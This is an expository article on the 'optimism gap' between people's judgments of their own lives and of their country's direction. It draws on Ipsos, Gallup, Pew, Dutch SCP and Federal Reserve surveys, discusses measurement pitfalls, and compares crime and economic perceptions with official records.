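# The optimism gap between judgments of one's own life and of society's direction

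## What the optimism gap is and how it came to be measured

In September 2026 the polling company Ipsos (2026) published results from nearly 30,000 interviews in 38 markets. Of the respondents, 55% were optimistic about themselves and their families, 36% about their country, and only 25% about the state of the world over the next year. The difference between 55% and 36% is an example of the optimism gap, the gap between how favourably people judge their own lives and how favourably they judge their society.

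In most of the countries they survey, pollsters find that people judge their own lives more favorably than their country's direction. Whether this gap proves that people are wrong about their country, as some writers claim, depends on what pollsters ask and how analysts compare the answers, both of which vary a good deal.

### Level, change and expectation

Personal judgments are survey answers about one's own life, finances, family or future, while societal judgments are about the state or direction of one's country or the world. Either kind can concern a level (how things are), a change (how things have changed) or an expectation (how the respondent thinks they will be).

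People often answer questions about their country's present and its future differently. Pew Research Center's *On the Country's 250th Anniversary* (2026) brings together surveys in which 29% of American adults were satisfied with the way things were going in the country in January 2026, and 48% were optimistic about its future three months later. Answers about the future also depend on the wording of the question. While 40% thought the country's best years lay ahead, 33% expected it to be less politically divided by 2050. In a 30-country survey by Ipsos (2025), 66% of respondents called 2025 a bad year for their country, but 71% predicted that 2026 would be better. Those shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have given both answers.

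A fair comparison therefore asks the same type of question about a person's own life and about society. Someone who says "my life is good" and "the country is getting worse" has described the current state of one and the change in the other, and might add, if asked, that their own life is getting worse too. *Why We're So Pessimistic* (Patheos, 2011) describes a better-matched case, from interviews by the journalism professor Nicholas Lemann. In the 1980s, Lemann traced people who appeared in photographs from the 1940s. Almost all of them said that their own lives had improved over those forty years, and the great majority thought that American life as a whole had gotten worse over the same period.

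Some common questions could belong to more than one type. The polling firm Gallup (2025) asks Americans whether they are satisfied "with the way things are going in the United States at this time". A respondent who thinks the country is rich but in decline could reasonably answer either way.

### Computing the gap

Analysts usually measure the gap by subtracting the share of people who judge society favourably from the share who judge their own lives favourably. For the Ipsos figures above, the gap is 19 percentage points for the country and 30 for the world. When respondents give numerical ratings, analysts subtract one average from the other.

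The size of the gap depends on which answers count as favourable. In January 2025, according to Gallup's *New Low in U.S. 'Very Satisfied' With Personal Life* (2025), 44% of Americans were very satisfied with their personal lives and 37% were somewhat satisfied. For the country, the shares were 4% and 16%. Counting only the very satisfied gives a gap of 40 points, and including the somewhat satisfied raises it to 61.

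Gallup offers the same choices on both questions, but comparisons can mislead when the answer scales differ. In *Many people are individually optimistic but think the world is falling apart*, Hannah Ritchie uses US Federal Reserve data in which people are most positive about their own finances, less so about the local economy and least about the national one. Her footnote explains that the personal figure counts people who are "doing okay" or "living comfortably", while the figures for the economy count answers of "good or excellent". Okay is an easier standard to meet than good. Suppose people judged their own finances and the national economy exactly alike, with 30% calling each good, 45% okay and 25% poor. Counting "okay or better" for households and "good or better" for the economy would produce 75% against 30%, a 45-point gap caused entirely by the different cutoffs.

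Subtraction also gives only a minimum for how many individuals hold the two views together. If a share *P* of respondents is favourable about their own lives and a share *S* about their society, at least *P* − *S* of all respondents must be favourable about their own lives but not about society. For the Ipsos country figures that minimum is 19%, but the true share could be as high as 55%. Finding it requires each respondent's answers to both questions.

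### From Cantril's ladder to Schnabel's formula

Systematic measurement of both judgments goes back to Hadley Cantril, an American public opinion researcher. According to the biographical article *Hadley Cantril*, he is perhaps best known for a scale from *The Pattern of Human Concerns* (1965), now usually called Cantril's ladder. The entry *Cantril & Roll (1971)* in the World Database of Happiness, an online archive of happiness research, describes how a 1964 American survey used it. Interviewers first asked people to describe, in their own words, the best and worst lives they could imagine. They then showed a picture of a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, with the best possible life at the top and the worst at the bottom. People placed themselves on it as they had been five years earlier, as they expected to be in five years, and as they were at present.

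Cantril used a parallel ladder for the nation, with the respondent's greatest hopes for the country at the top and worst fears at the bottom. Interviewers asked 18,653 people in 14 countries to use it, face to face, around 1960, according to *Study Cantril (1965)* in the World Database of Happiness.

Cantril called the scale "self-anchoring" because each respondent decides what the top and bottom mean. This avoids imposing the researcher's idea of a good life, but it also means that the same rung can mean different things on the two ladders. A person with modest wishes for herself and grand ones for her country may put herself on rung 8 and the country on rung 5 only because her ideal for the country is so high.

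The early American results showed no optimism gap. In 1959, according to Patheos, Americans gave their own lives an average of 6.6 and the nation 6.7. World Database of Happiness reports a correlation of just +0.08 between the two ratings of the present among the 1,549 Americans in that year's survey, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so the averages were not close because people judged the country by how they themselves were doing. By 2008 the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. Personal ratings had hardly moved, and nearly all of the one-rung gap came from the fall in the national rating.

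The change was already visible by the early 1970s, when the research organisation Potomac Associates repeated the ladder questions. Time's *A Different Fourth* reported on one of the organisation's studies, *Hopes and Fears of the American People*, in which many people felt that the country had slid backward over the previous five years, and nearly half thought national tensions were serious enough to lead to a "real breakdown". A Time essay on a later round reported that Americans on average thought they were better off than five years before and expected to do better still, while their confidence in the country's future had dropped sharply.

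In January 1997 Pew Research Center published a national survey report titled *The Optimism Gap Grows*. Pew had asked 1,204 adults the ladder questions the previous November. It classed 55% of them as optimists about their personal lives and 41% as optimists about the nation's future, and called the gap the largest on record. The gap is 14 points if only optimists are counted. Pessimists made up 13% on the personal side and 33% on the national side, and subtracting them from the optimists gives a balance of +42 for people's own lives and +8 for the country, a gap of 34 points.

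On average, people expected the country to rate 5.7 in five years, lower than in any of the 12 previous surveys, which went back 36 years. Only the spring 1974 survey, taken during Watergate, had come close. Democrats, whose president Bill Clinton had just won re-election, gave the country's future an average of 6.4, and Republicans gave it 5.0. The parties had been much closer in 1972, under a Republican president, when Republicans gave it 6.6 and Democrats 6.3. Pew also asked about 17 national problems, and on 15 of them more people saw the country losing ground than gaining it. These included crime and the budget deficit, although official figures on both were improving at the time. This is better evidence of error than the gap itself, because it compares opinion with a benchmark, an outside measurement used to check a judgment.

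Pew noted in a footnote that Americans had felt as positively about the country as about themselves only in the 1950s and early 1960s. If so, the gap cannot simply be a fixed feature of how people answer such questions, since their answers on the same ladder once showed no gap.

The best-known treatment of the subject is the journalist David Whitman's 1998 book, *The Optimism Gap*. Later writers often credit him with the term, although Pew had used it in print a year earlier. Whitman showed how far the pattern extended beyond people's general ratings of their lives and the nation. As Daniel Pink summarises it in *I'm OK; You're doomed* (2009), people think that their own marriage is strong but marriage in general is weak, that their child's school is excellent but public education is bad, and that their own American car runs well but American cars are shoddy.

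The Dutch expression for this gap is "I'm fine, but we're not doing well". The sociologist Paul Schnabel, then director of the Sociaal en Cultureel Planbureau (SCP), the Dutch government's social research institute, used it around 2000 to sum up the national mood. In his book of that title, *Met mij gaat het goed, met ons gaat het slecht* (2018), Schnabel recalls how odd the mood was at a time when unemployment had fallen to almost nothing, household incomes had risen strongly and foreign leaders were praising the Dutch model. Within two years the politician Pim Fortuyn had built a movement on discontent that the governing parties had barely noticed.

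The SCP has measured this mood every quarter since 2008. For years about 65% of the Dutch thought that the country was heading in the wrong direction. They were much less harsh when they marked life in Dutch society on a ten-point scale, giving it 6.4 in 2002 and 6.7 in 2017. Those are passing marks, though lower than the 8 or more that over two thirds gave their own lives.

Schnabel calls the formula a simplification. It briefly stopped fitting in the year his book came out, when half the population thought the country was going the right way and fewer than 40% disagreed. SCP (2019) put the favourable share at 49% in January 2018, against an average of 30% for 2008 to 2019, and found that people mostly gave the economy as their reason. By April 2019 the share had fallen to 35%. Ritchie's summary of the book, that the Dutch "always" thought their country was doing poorly, is therefore slightly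 too strong. The gap narrows in good times, though at least in this case it soon widened again.

### Why both judgments can be true

In February 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, Pink wrote about a CNN poll in which three in four Americans said things were going well for them personally, while 21% said things were going well in the country. He called the two views "incompatible". They seem contradictory because a country consists of people, and most of these people said they were fine.

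The inference fails for two reasons. First, a country can be in trouble while most of its people are not. If a quarter of the population is doing badly, the other three quarters may reasonably say that the country is doing badly even though they are comfortable themselves. Several of Pink's readers made this point in their comments. One, the only full-time worker in a household of three adults, wrote that things were going well personally "but not for lots of others". Another had a secure job but walked each day past the doors of colleagues who expected to lose theirs.

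The other reason is that much of what people judge about a country lies outside their private lives. Courts, public debt, the conduct of government and relations with other states can all deteriorate while people's wages and their children's schooling are fine. Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government* (2026) reports an extreme case, using Gallup data from January 2026. With a Republican in the White House, 80% of Democrats were satisfied with their personal lives, 12% with the American system of government and 3% with the way things were going in the country. Being satisfied with one's own life is consistent with believing that the country's institutions are failing, even if these Democrats were too gloomy or swayed by party loyalty.

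Ritchie accepts that people can coherently see poverty as a problem for others but not for themselves. She is suspicious because the differences are so large and so consistent. In Britain, for example, 32% called immigration an important issue for the country and 4% called it important to them personally. But consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a problem affects one household in ten, the other nine can reasonably call it the country's problem and not their own. This pattern would therefore appear across issues even if everyone were perfectly informed.

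The two judgments can conflict when the societal one is about other people's private lives. If most married people say their own marriage is strong and most also believe the typical marriage is weak, some of them are mistaken. They may be overrating their own marriages or underrating other people's, and we can't tell which from the gap alone. Finding out requires a benchmark, and many societal judgments, such as whether the country is on the right track, have no agreed benchmark.

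Schnabel argues that comfortable people may worry sincerely, because if "we" are doing badly, that is always a threat to "me". He compares their position to living in the quiet eye of a hurricane. The comparison suits slow changes that nobody yet feels at home, such as the gradual disempowerment that some researchers fear from AI, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over their roles. People could stay comfortable through much of this process, and the loss would show in society before it showed in private life. Any early sign of it in opinion surveys would therefore have to come from judgments of society, but in the United States more people have already been dissatisfied than satisfied with the country for over twenty years.

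## Repeated surveys of the same two questions

A single poll can show that an optimism gap existed in one place at one time. To learn whether the gap lasts and which judgment changes when it widens, pollsters have to ask new samples the same two questions year after year. Ipsos does this in about 30 countries, and Gallup has done it in the United States since 1979.

### Good and bad years in 30 countries

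Each autumn Ipsos asks people whether they agree that it has been "a bad year for my country" and "a bad year for me and my family". For the *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025), the newest edition as of early December 2026, the company interviewed 23,642 adults under 75 in 30 countries between 24 October and 7 November 2025. The two statements are well matched because they cover the same twelve months and have the same four answer options, from "agree very much" to "disagree very much". Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, but that would raise both figures and leave the difference between them about the same.

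On average across the countries Ipsos surveyed, 50% of respondents called 2025 a bad year for themselves and their families, while 66% called it a bad year for their country. Ipsos does not weight the countries by population, so Ireland counts as much as India.

| Year | Bad for my country | Bad for me and my family | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 65% | 50% | 15 |
| 2020 | 90% | 70% | 20 |
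| 2021 | 77% | 58% | 19 |
| 2022 | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| 2023 | 70% | 53% | 17 |
| 2024 | 65% | 51% | 14 |
| 2025 | 66% | 50% | 16 |

Both judgments were at their worst in the pandemic year of 2020. The share calling the year bad for their country rose by 25 points and the share calling it bad for their family rose by 20, and both fell over the next four years. The gap stayed between 14 and 20 points throughout, so whatever causes it was present before the pandemic and after it. The 2020 figures are also evidence against the idea that people call their own lives fine whatever happens, since 70% did not that year.

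Changes of a point or two mean little here, because they can depend on which countries are included. In the table, the share calling the year bad for their country rises from 65% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. When Ipsos compares only the countries that took part in both years, the share falls slightly, from 67%.

The 71% who were optimistic about 2026 were answering about their own lives. Ipsos shortens the statement in its trend chart, but the full version in the country tables is that 2026 will be "a better year for me". The nearest societal statement, that people in the respondent's country will start to feel more optimistic about the long-term future, drew 52% agreement. The personal statement drew more agreement in all 30 countries. The two statements are not directly comparable, since one is about having a better year and the other is about public optimism, but the gap is in the same direction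 as for the year just past.

### Where the gap is large and where it is missing

In 25 of the 30 countries, the share of respondents who called 2025 a bad year for their country was at least 10 points higher than the share who called it bad for their family. France had the largest difference, with 85% against 45%, so at least 40% of French respondents must have thought the year was bad for France but not for their own families. Great Britain was next, with 76% against 42%, followed by the Netherlands, with 60% against 30%.

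The French and Dutch gaps have different sources. The French were only a little more content with their own year than the average respondent, and they tied with South Koreans as the most negative about their country. The Dutch were less negative than average about their country, but their gap is wide because they were by far the most content with their own year. Schnabel's formula fits the Dutch, though its first half accounts for most of their gap.

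Four countries had a gap of five points or less. In Argentina 68% called the year bad for the country and 67% bad for their family. In India both figures were 62%. In Malaysia they were 47% and 42%, and in Singapore slightly more people called the year bad for their family (48%) than for the country (45%). In Argentina and India the two judgments agreed because most people called the year bad for both, while in Malaysia and Singapore fewer than half did for either.

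Some of these exceptions rest on small samples. Ipsos interviewed only about 500 people in each of Argentina, Malaysia and Singapore, and it puts the precision of a figure from a sample that size at plus or minus 5 points, so Singapore's three-point reversal could easily be chance. Ipsos also reports each country's change since 2024, from which the 2024 gaps can be calculated. They were about 5 points in Argentina, 2 in Singapore and 1 in Malaysia, so the gap was small in all three countries two years running. India's gap was about 10 points in 2024. It vanished in 2025 because the share of Indians calling the year bad for their country fell by nine points, while their judgment of their own year barely changed.

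Singapore and Argentina also show an ordinary gap on the questions about the future. In Singapore, 67% expected a better year for themselves and 53% expected their compatriots to grow more optimistic. In Argentina, the figures were 83% and 70%. The gaps in India and Malaysia are smaller, at 4 and 5 points.

The samples behind the exceptions are unusual. Ipsos treats 16 of its national samples, including Argentina's, as representative of the adult population under 75. In 13 other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, its online respondents are more urban, better educated or richer than the population. The Indian sample is urban, and interviewers questioned about 1,800 of its 2,200 respondents face to face. These differences make the figures harder to compare with the rest, but they do not obviously explain why the gap is missing. Richer people have probably had better years than their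 compatriots, which would tend to widen the gap unless they also judge their country more favorably.

The national gaps average about 23 points in the 12 European countries, 13 in the six Latin American ones and 11 in the seven Asian ones, with Türkiye counted in neither Europe nor Asia. The survey does not cover China, where psychologists have studied the same contrast in the laboratory.

### Europe and the question of the future

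The most detailed European survey was about the future rather than the past year. In December 2019 the eupinions project of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, interviewed more than 12,000 EU citizens. *The Optimism Gap* (de Vries and Hoffmann 2020) reports that 58% were optimistic about their own future and 42% about their country's. Ipsos also found a 16-point gap for 2025, but it used different questions in a different set of countries, and the COVID-19 pandemic came between the two surveys.

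The project also drew samples large enough to represent seven member states:

| December 2019 | Optimistic about own future | Optimistic about country's future | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 62% | 40% | 22 |
| Germany | 65% | 44% | 21 |
| Poland | 67% | 48% | 19 |
| Italy | 44% | 28% | 16 |
| Belgium | 50% | 36% | 14 |
| Netherlands | 63% | 49% | 14 |
| France | 39% | 31% | 8 |

France, which had the widest gap in the Ipsos survey, has the narrowest here. The surveys were six years apart, but the difference in question type probably matters more. The French were pessimistic about their own futures in 2019 and again in the Ipsos survey, where 41% expected a better year for themselves, the lowest share among 30 countries. People can find the past year tolerable for themselves and still expect little from the next one. A ranking of countries by optimism gap therefore applies only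 to the survey question it is based on.

Among respondents aged 16 to 25, 63% were optimistic about their own future, compared with 53% of those aged 56 to 70, but 42% of both groups were optimistic about their country. The gap was therefore 21 points in the younger group and 11 in the older one. De Vries and Hoffmann single out women and the highly educated as the groups with the largest gaps, but at 17 and 18 points these are barely above average, and they report larger gaps for people under 36.

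In every country except Poland, supporters of far-right populist parties were the most pessimistic about both their own future and their country's. In Poland, supporters of Wiosna, a new social-liberal party, were the most pessimistic about both. These voters are alarmed about their own lives as well as society, so they do not fit the picture of people who are comfortable at home and alarmed only about society.

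The two eupinions questions are worded slightly differently. The societal question asks whether people feel "optimistic or pessimistic", and the personal question asks whether their outlook is "positive or negative". Neither has a neutral option, so people who expect little change have to choose one or the other. If they tend to choose the positive answer for themselves and the pessimistic one for their country, the format widens the gap.

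### American answers since 1979

Gallup's American series covers a much longer period. *Mood of the Nation* (2025) contains the complete record up to January 2025. Gallup's interviewers asked both satisfaction questions by telephone. The table below gives some of the high and low points.

| Poll | Satisfied with own life | Satisfied with the country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1979 | 73% | 12% | 61 |
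| March 1986 | 84% | 66% | 18 |
| January 1992 | 77% | 24% | 53 |
| December 2001 | 84% | 70% | 14 |
| December 2008 | 80% | 10% | 70 |
| January 2020 | 90% | 41% | 49 |
| January 2021 | 82% | 11% | 71 |
| January 2025 | 81% | 20% | 61 |

The share of Americans satisfied with their own lives has stayed between 73% and 90% for 45 years. The share satisfied with the country has ranged from 7% in October 2008 to 71% in February 1999. Almost every change in the size of the gap therefore comes from a change in what people think of the country.

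Some of those changes had little to do with how well the country was working. Satisfaction with the country rose from 32% of Americans at the start of January 1991 to 62% two weeks later, when the Gulf War was under way. Satisfaction with personal life rose only from 84% to 86%. Satisfaction with the country also rose from 43% in the days before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 61% within the week and 70% by December, when the gap was the narrowest in the whole series. Gallup's analysts call such episodes rallying events. National unity may be a real good, but few people would say the United States was in much better condition in December 2001 than in early September, so a narrowing gap does not by itself show that society is improving.

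In January 2025, people in richer households were more satisfied with their own lives than people in poorer ones, but less satisfied with the country. Among those with household incomes of $100,000 or more, 92% were satisfied with their own lives and 16% with the country, a gap of 76 points. Among those with household incomes under $50,000, the figures were 76% and 29%, a gap of 47 points. Each group included at most a few hundred people, and income overlaps with party, race and age, so these figures are not enough to conclude that higher income itself makes people less satisfied with the country.

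### The president's party

The largest swings in American answers now come with a change of president. In January 2025, in Joe Biden's last weeks in office, 10% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. In February, after Donald Trump's inauguration, 68% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats were satisfied. According to Gallup's *Record Surge in Republican Satisfaction With State of Nation*, the 58-point Republican rise was the largest between two polls for any party group since Gallup's party records began in 1991, well above the 40-point Democratic rise in 2021.

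The same article reports that Gallup's national figure was 34% in February 2025, up from 20% in January. Brookings gives 34% as the national figure for January 2026. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans think the country's best days are behind us* reports 29% for January 2026, but Pew's question is slightly different, so its result can't be used to check the Brookings figure. Brookings may be right, but because Gallup's own reporting dates the 34% to February 2025, it is safer to use it for that month only.

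By November 2026 the surge had gone. Gallup interviewed 1,002 adults by telephone from 4 to 19 November, after Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. *GOP Satisfaction With US 'Absolutely Plummeting'* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that 18% were satisfied with the country's direction and 79% were dissatisfied. Republican satisfaction had fallen from 78% in March 2025 to 39%. In October it had still been 55%, and national satisfaction had been 23%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Satisfaction With Country's Direction Falls to 18% in Gallup Poll* (2026). Only 5% of Democrats were satisfied, so their satisfaction had little room to fall further.

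Personal judgments also follow the presidency, though less closely. In January 2025, Gallup found 75% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats satisfied with their own lives. A year later, with their party in the White House, about 92% of Republicans were satisfied, a rise of some 17 points. Brookings reports 80% for Democrats, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded for them. The parties were much closer in 2016 and 2017, at 89% and 84%. Democrats' optimism gap of 77 points in January 2026 is wider than any Gallup has recorded for Americans as a whole.

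Besides these swings, Americans' satisfaction with the country has slowly declined. In *Democrats Have Historically Dim View of National Conditions*, Saad and Hogenboom-Jones averaged satisfaction with 25 aspects of the country, such as the economy, public education and race relations, that Gallup has asked about in most Januaries since 2001. The average passed 50% only once, in January 2002. It stayed between 42% and 49% for the next two decades, fell to 40% in January 2021 and reached its lowest point, 36%, in January 2026.

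That series could reflect a public slowly noticing that things are getting worse, or partisans judging the other side's presidents more harshly than they used to. On a related set of 30 measures, which includes some about people's own circumstances, the average share of positive ratings fell among Republicans from 59% in Trump's first term to 54% in the first year of his second. Among Democrats it fell more than twice as far, from 39% to 27%. People whose party is out of power are not always so dissatisfied, though. During Bill Clinton's second term, 50% of Republicans were satisfied with the country's direction, the highest figure for any party out of power.

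### Americans' expectations for their own lives

Americans' satisfaction with their personal lives looks steady partly because Gallup's basic question groups the very satisfied with the somewhat satisfied. The share who are *very* satisfied fell from 65% in January 2020 to 44% in January 2025, while the combined share fell only from 90% to 81%. The very satisfied share fell 43 points among Republicans and five among Democrats. Those five years included a pandemic, high inflation and a change of president, so changes in people's finances cannot fully explain the party difference.

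Expectations have fallen as well. Gallup also asks Americans to place their present and future lives on Cantril's ladder. *American Optimism Slumps to Record Low*, based on 22,125 interviews over the four quarters of 2025, reports that 59.2% expected a high-quality life in five years. This was the lowest share since the measure began almost two decades ago and 9.1 points below 2020. Most of the fall came between 2021 and 2023, when inflation was high. Between 2021 and 2024, the share fell by about five points among Democrats, independents, and Republicans alike. In 2025 it fell 3.5 points overall, but 7.6 points among Democrats, 1.5 among independents, and hardly at all among Republicans.

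People's ratings of their current lives and their expectations for the future usually move together in this series, as AP's *New Gallup poll reveals depth of Americans' gloom about the future* points out. In 2020, however, the share rating their current life highly fell to 59.5%, the lowest on record, while expectations rose to near their record high. People in the first months of the pandemic seem to have expected the hardship to be temporary. Salai (2026) gives the current-life figure for 2025 as 62.1%, down from 64.8% in 2024 but still above the 2020 low, while expectations were the lowest yet.

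Ipsos found a similar fall with different questions. The share of Americans who were positive about their own lives dropped from 73% in 2024 to 57% in 2026, and the share fell by 16 points in Brazil and 11 in South Africa. So optimism about one's own life can decline within a few years. When it does, the optimism gap may narrow while people become less hopeful about both their own lives and society, which is another reason to look at both judgments as well as the gap.

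### What a series of polls can and cannot establish

All these series are repeated cross-sections, meaning each round interviews a new sample of people. They measure well how large the gap is on a given question, how long it lasts and whether the two judgments rise and fall together, but they cannot track changes in individuals. When Republicans' satisfaction with their own lives rises by 17 points in a year, some of the change may come from contented people starting to call themselves Republicans and discontented people stopping. A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could separate these shifts in party identification from changes in individuals' satisfaction.

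A second limitation is that national averages cannot show whether individuals generalise from their own lives to the nation. Across the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, the share of people calling the year bad for their country correlates at about 0.57 with the share calling it bad for their family. Yet in the 1959 American ladder survey, individuals' ratings of their own lives and of the nation were almost unrelated. These results are compatible, because a recession can worsen both averages in a country even if the people who lost their jobs are no gloomier about the nation than their neighbours.

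The surveys also cannot show who is right. In the average country in 2025, half the respondents said that their own family had a bad year. If everyone knew this, they might all call it a bad year for the country, which would produce a gap of 50 points even though no one was mistaken. The actual gap of 16 points therefore does not require any error. The Dutch answers are harder to explain this way, since only 30% reported a bad year for their family and 60% reported one for the country. Even there, people may have been thinking of matters outside the household, such as politics.

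The surveys also don't test explanations for the gap. De Vries and Hoffmann suggest that people feel anxious because the processes shaping society are too complex for them to influence. This is plausible, but the survey they describe asked people how they saw the future, and its results would look the same if the cause were news coverage, party loyalty or real national decline.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. In the United States, Ipsos found a 16-point gap in autumn 2025, when 68% called the year bad for the country and 52% called it bad for their family. Gallup found a 61-point gap in January 2025. The two results differ partly because the surveys ask different questions, and people can have a bad year and still be satisfied with their lives. The interview method may also contribute. Ipsos' American respondents fill in an online form, while Gallup's talk to an interviewer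 by telephone, and people may find it harder to tell a stranger that their life is going badly than to tick a box.

Question order may also play a part. Gallup asks about the country first, then how strongly people feel about it, and then introduces the personal question with "Now turning to your own life". After thinking about the country's troubles, most people may see their own lives as good by comparison, and the introduction marks the two as separate subjects. Reversing the order for a random half of the sample would measure the effect. If the order has stayed the same since 1979, it distorts the size of the gap more than changes in the gap over time, so the rise from 14 points in December 2001 to 71 in January 2021 is much firmer evidence than either number alone.

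## Judgments that can be checked against outside records

Outside records exist for a few of the subjects that pollsters ask about, such as police counts of crimes, school test results, and surveys of how many people call themselves happy. These records can reveal an error in people's judgments only if they measure what the pollster asked about, over the same period. Some of the most familiar examples of the optimism gap don't meet that condition.

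### Household finances and the national economy

The US Federal Reserve has surveyed adults about their finances every year since 2013. The October 2025 survey had a sample of over 12,000 (Lloro, Zabek and Merry, 2026, *Highlights from the 2025 Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking*). The results below come from the Federal Reserve's *Overall Financial Well-Being*.

| Share of adults who say that | 2019 | 2025 | Change in points |
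|---|---|---|---|
| they are doing okay or living comfortably | 75% | 73% | −2 |
| the local economy is good or excellent | 63% | 45% | −18 |
| the national economy is good or excellent | about half | about a quarter | about −25 |

The household and economy questions use different answer scales, so the falls since 2019 are better evidence than the gap between 73% and a quarter. The falls could still mislead if many households had moved from "living comfortably" to "doing okay", because both answers count as favourable. But the share living comfortably has stayed at around 34% since 2022, so there has been no such shift recently.

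Official statistics for the same six years show no collapse like the one in the national ratings. After inflation, US output grew by more than a tenth and average hourly pay by a few percent. Unemployment rose from 3.6% to about 4.4%, still low by historical standards. Consumer prices, however, rose by about a quarter. The output figures give little reason to rate the economy lower, but someone who judges it by the cost of groceries and rent would see a strong reason, even though wages on average kept up.

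Many Americans do seem to judge the economy by prices. Just over nine in ten told the Federal Reserve that price increases were a concern, and 66% of those with incomes under $50,000 called them a major concern. Changes in local ratings in 2025 fit this pattern. Outside metropolitan areas, the share of people calling their local economy good or excellent rose by 6 points, while the share saying higher prices had left them worse off fell sharply. Inside metropolitan areas, good or excellent ratings fell by 3 points, and the share saying prices had left them worse off fell only slightly. Lloro and colleagues call employment solid despite some softening, but 42% of adults were also worried about finding or keeping a job, up from 37% a year earlier.

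People's answers about their own lives are also less positive when the question is about change. While 73% said they were doing at least okay, 28% said they were worse off than a year before, 23% said they were better off, and 49% reported no change. The belief that the economy was getting worse was therefore consistent with what households said about their own recent past.

People who rate the national economy are not estimating how the average household is doing, and they may be anticipating a downturn that has not yet reached household budgets. If the Federal Reserve had asked people what share of Americans were doing at least okay financially, it could have compared their guesses with the 73% who said they were. But nobody can say what share of people should call an economy "good" when output has risen by a tenth and prices by a quarter.

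### Crime

Beliefs about crime can be checked more strictly, because Gallup asks about a change that two government agencies measure. It asks whether there is more or less crime in the United States than a year ago, and then asks the same about the respondent's own area. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) reports that in October 2025, 49% said there was more crime in the country, 33% said there was less, and 8% volunteered that it was about the same. For their own area, 30% said there was more.

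The FBI compiles crimes that police forces record. Its preliminary figures for 2025, reported by News From The States, show violent crime down 9.3% from 2024, murder down 18.1% and property crime down 12.4%. Police records miss crimes that victims never report, so the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics also runs the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which asks about 240,000 people a year what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* reports that the rate of violent crime excluding simple assault fell by 25%, from 9.9 to 7.4 per 1,000 people aged 12 or older. Property crime fell by 19%, from 138.0 to 111.2 per 1,000 households.

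EconoTimes' *U.S. Serious Violent Victimization Rate Fell 25% in 2025* (2026) notes that the broader rate, which includes simple assault, did not change by a statistically significant amount. The agency also redesigned the survey. Asher's *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026) explains that the new estimates are not comparable with those from before 2024 and may change when the agency publishes final figures in 2027. Still, two sources with different weaknesses both show that crime fell a lot, and neither supports the 49% who believed it rose.

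The local answers may well have been correct, because crime can rise in the neighbourhoods of the 30% who reported an increase while falling in the country as a whole. The national question has one right answer, which only a third of respondents gave in 2025.

A year later, the public's view was somewhat closer to the records. *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (Asher, 2026), from a newsletter on crime statistics, reports that 46% of respondents to Gallup's November 2026 poll said crime had risen nationally, the lowest share since 2001. The FBI's preliminary data for the first half of 2026 point to a further decline, according to WYDaily (2026), so nearly half the public was still mistaken.

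Better information also explains little of the improvement in accuracy. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who thought crime was rising fell from 90% to 35%, while the share of Democrats rose from 29% to 45%. Crime fell throughout, so Democrats became less accurate even as the decline sped up. In 27 of the 32 years that Asher examined, supporters of the president's party were less likely than their opponents to think crime was rising. The national average became more accurate mainly because Republicans, who had been the least accurate, now had a president from their own party.

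This error has lasted for decades. *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) compares Gallup's survey answers with police records, victimization data and homicide rates. In every year that Gallup asked from 1989 to 2024, except 2000 and 2001, more than half of respondents said that crime was up. Between 2005 and 2024 the share averaged 69%, although crime fell in nearly all of those years. By 2024 the rate of violent victimization was about a third of its 1993 level.

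In the 1990s, opinion and crime seemed to move together. The share of people who said there was more crime than the year before fell from 89% in 1992 to 42% in 2001, while crime itself declined. But if people had been following the yearly change, they should have answered "less" as soon as the decline began. The gradual fall suggests that they were judging the level of crime rather than the change, and answering "more" when they meant "a lot". Even that reading does little to explain the later answers, since crime kept falling after 2001 while the share saying "more" rose again.

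Americans' judgments of national crime were more accurate after 2019. The homicide rate rose by 31% between 2019 and 2020, and Lopez and Graham find that perceptions of national crime followed both that rise and the fall in homicides from 2023 to 2024. In October 2023, 77% told Gallup that national crime had risen over the past year, which described that year poorly but the period since the pandemic began somewhat better. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025), violence by strangers rose from 7.1 to 10.8 per 1,000 people between 2020 and 2024, and violence with a weapon from 3.4 to 5.4. Starting from 2020 exaggerates the rise, because lockdowns kept many people at home that year, but some of the increase has outlasted the pandemic. WYDaily reports that the rate of aggravated assault in 2025, at 238 per 100,000 people, was still higher than in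 any year from 2013 to 2015, so Americans who remember those years as less violent are right about that offence.

Local judgments are also an imperfect guide to crime. The share of Americans who thought crime had increased in their own area fell from 43% in 2019 to 38% in 2020, while homicides rose sharply. The share was 55% in October 2023.

Lopez and Graham matched about 7,500 Gallup respondents from 2009 to 2021 with crime rates in their counties. Each additional type of crime that a household had suffered in the past year was associated with about 30% higher odds of saying that crime was up in the country, and 56% higher odds of saying so about the local area. The odds are the probability of saying that crime was up divided by the probability of not saying so. Respondents who approved of the president had 55% lower odds of saying that crime was up in the country and 36% lower odds for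 the local area. Personal experience was thus more strongly associated with the local judgment, and politics with the national one. Higher property crime in the county was also associated with both beliefs, but the county's rate of violent crime made no significant difference once the models included the other variables. These are associations, and as Lopez and Graham note, someone may approve of the president because they think that crime is down.

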